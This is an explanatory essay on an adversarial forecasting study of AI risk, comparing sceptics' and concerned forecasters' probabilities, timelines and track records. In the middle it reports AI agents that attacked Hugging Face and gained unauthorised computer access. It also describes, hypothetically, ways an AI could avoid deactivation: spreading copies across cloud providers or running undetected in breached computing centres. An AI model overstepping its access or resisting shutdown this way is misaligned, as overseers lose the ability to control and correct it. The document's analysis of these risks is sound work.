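Blake gave the finding a 15 percent chance and Yael 31.5 percent, which the researchers combined into about 22 percent. On average, the answer should therefore narrow the gap between the two by about 1 percentage point, or roughly 5 percent of it, mostly because Yael would become less worried if evaluators found nothing. If evaluators do find the abilities, the gap will widen.

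Other pairs of forecasters would respond differently. For one pair, learning whether evaluators had found the abilities should remove about 23 percent of their disagreement. Some concerned forecasters would be reassured if evaluators did find them, because that would show that testing could catch a danger in time.

The question stays open for another four years, and the events of 2026 don't settle it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained access to computers without permission, which is close to acquiring resources. But an evaluator would have to establish all three abilities, and in October METR still judged Anthropic's models too weak to cause a catastrophe.

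The wording could also cause disagreement. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong asked what avoiding deactivation means. It might mean renting servers from several cloud companies, so that other copies start up if one is shut down, or breaking into secured computing centres and running there undetected. The reader thought the second would take a team of human engineers. A sceptic could accept that AI had done the easier one and still see no reason to worry, so the two sides would need to agree on the exact test beforehand.

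### Time and trust in arguments

Both groups expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

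Sceptics expected some important tasks to stay hard to automate for a long time, as driving has. They also thought robots would lag behind software and businesses would be slow to adopt new systems. The concerned forecasters expected AI to speed up its own development, and thought it could act through computers and people without robots.

FRI also asked about a wider set of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in life satisfaction. The table gives the median chance that AI would cause at least one of them. Because the figures are medians, those for each period don't add up exactly to the totals.

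| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

The two groups nearly agree over a thousand years, partly because the period is longer and partly because the question covers a wider set of harms. At the end of the study, the concerned thought catastrophe, narrowly defined, was about 170 times as likely as the sceptics did. For the wider set of harms, the ratio was less than five even for the years before 2100. The sceptics gave a 4 percent chance that human misuse of AI would make people very unhappy by 2100, twice the figure for the concerned. So a person can think extinction extremely unlikely and still doubt that AI will make life better.

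The groups also trusted different kinds of reasoning. Sceptics tended to list the steps that extinction would require and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned tended to do the same for survival. With five steps, each with even odds, the chance of extinction is about 3 percent by the first method and 97 percent by the second. The arithmetic is equally sound, so the result depends on which outcome a person thinks needs explaining. Sceptics pointed to humanity's long survival and the slow pace of most change, and the concerned pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

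Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about whether the concerned group's greater trust in long arguments was justified. One suggested that people who predict something unprecedented have to rely on theory because there are no historical examples. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that an argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. That worry is reasonable, but superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that closed within two years, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades.

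Despite these differences, some sceptics thought the risk was high enough to act on. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that AI would kill 60 percent of humanity.

### The forecasters' record on AI

The earlier tournament ran from June to October 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing persuasive arguments, barely changed the forecasts of either specialists or superforecasters. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

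Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given the AI advances that later happened an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent.

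These averages make both groups look somewhat worse than a full test would, because they cover only events that happened. A good forecaster gives low probabilities to many events, and a few of those will occur. A fair score would also count predicted advances that never came. Still, later forecasts missed in the same direction. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd was more optimistic about progress than most, but he had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

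In June 2026 FRI published new forecasts of when AI will outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates are close, so they can't explain any remaining disagreement between the two groups about how dangerous such AI would be.

FRI claimed in July 2026 that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters, though Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, disputes what the scores measure. On questions taken from prediction markets, FRI's benchmark gave forecasters the market's price, and Dominus found that none reliably beat it. *AI forecasting in 2026* also casts doubt on earlier claims of parity, because many relied on questions whose answers were already known and could leak into the test. Even a model that matched superforecasters on short-term questions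 would have no track record of forecasting catastrophes.

### Whether a miss about speed should count

If superforecasters were wrong about how fast AI would improve, their low forecasts of catastrophe may also be less credible. How much less depends on why those forecasts were low.

The sceptics in the 2023 study already gave a 90 percent chance of powerful AI by 2100. If they had been certain of it and changed nothing else, their forecast of catastrophe would have risen only from 0.12 to about 0.13 percent. Most of their confidence that catastrophe was unlikely came from other beliefs, including that AI would probably not want to kill everyone and that killing everyone is hard. An AI winning a mathematics medal ten years earlier than expected has little bearing on those beliefs.

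Their forecasts of wider harm depend much more on timing. They gave severe harm a 7.6 percent chance before 2100 and a 30 percent chance within a thousand years, partly because they expected AI to take centuries to become dominant. One said their view would be very different for the 22nd century or later. If the developments they expected in later centuries happen in this one, much of the later risk should also fall in this century. A sceptic who now expects much faster progress should therefore raise the 7.6 percent substantially, perhaps towards 30, unless they have also become more confident that people will respond in time.

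A reader who is unsure which group to trust might weight them equally, which gives about a 10 percent chance of catastrophe on the study's narrow definition. If the reader then considers the concerned group 2.5 times as credible because of the record on AI progress (roughly the ratio of 24.6 to 9.7), the estimate rises to about 14 percent. This probably overstates the change, because the experts in the tournament were not the same people as the concerned group, and people who are good at predicting progress may not be good at predicting danger.

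A forecaster's good record on the speed of AI progress does not favour catastrophe over abundance either. In Todd's review, company leaders made smaller errors than superforecasters, and leaders such as Altman and Amodei expect abundance.
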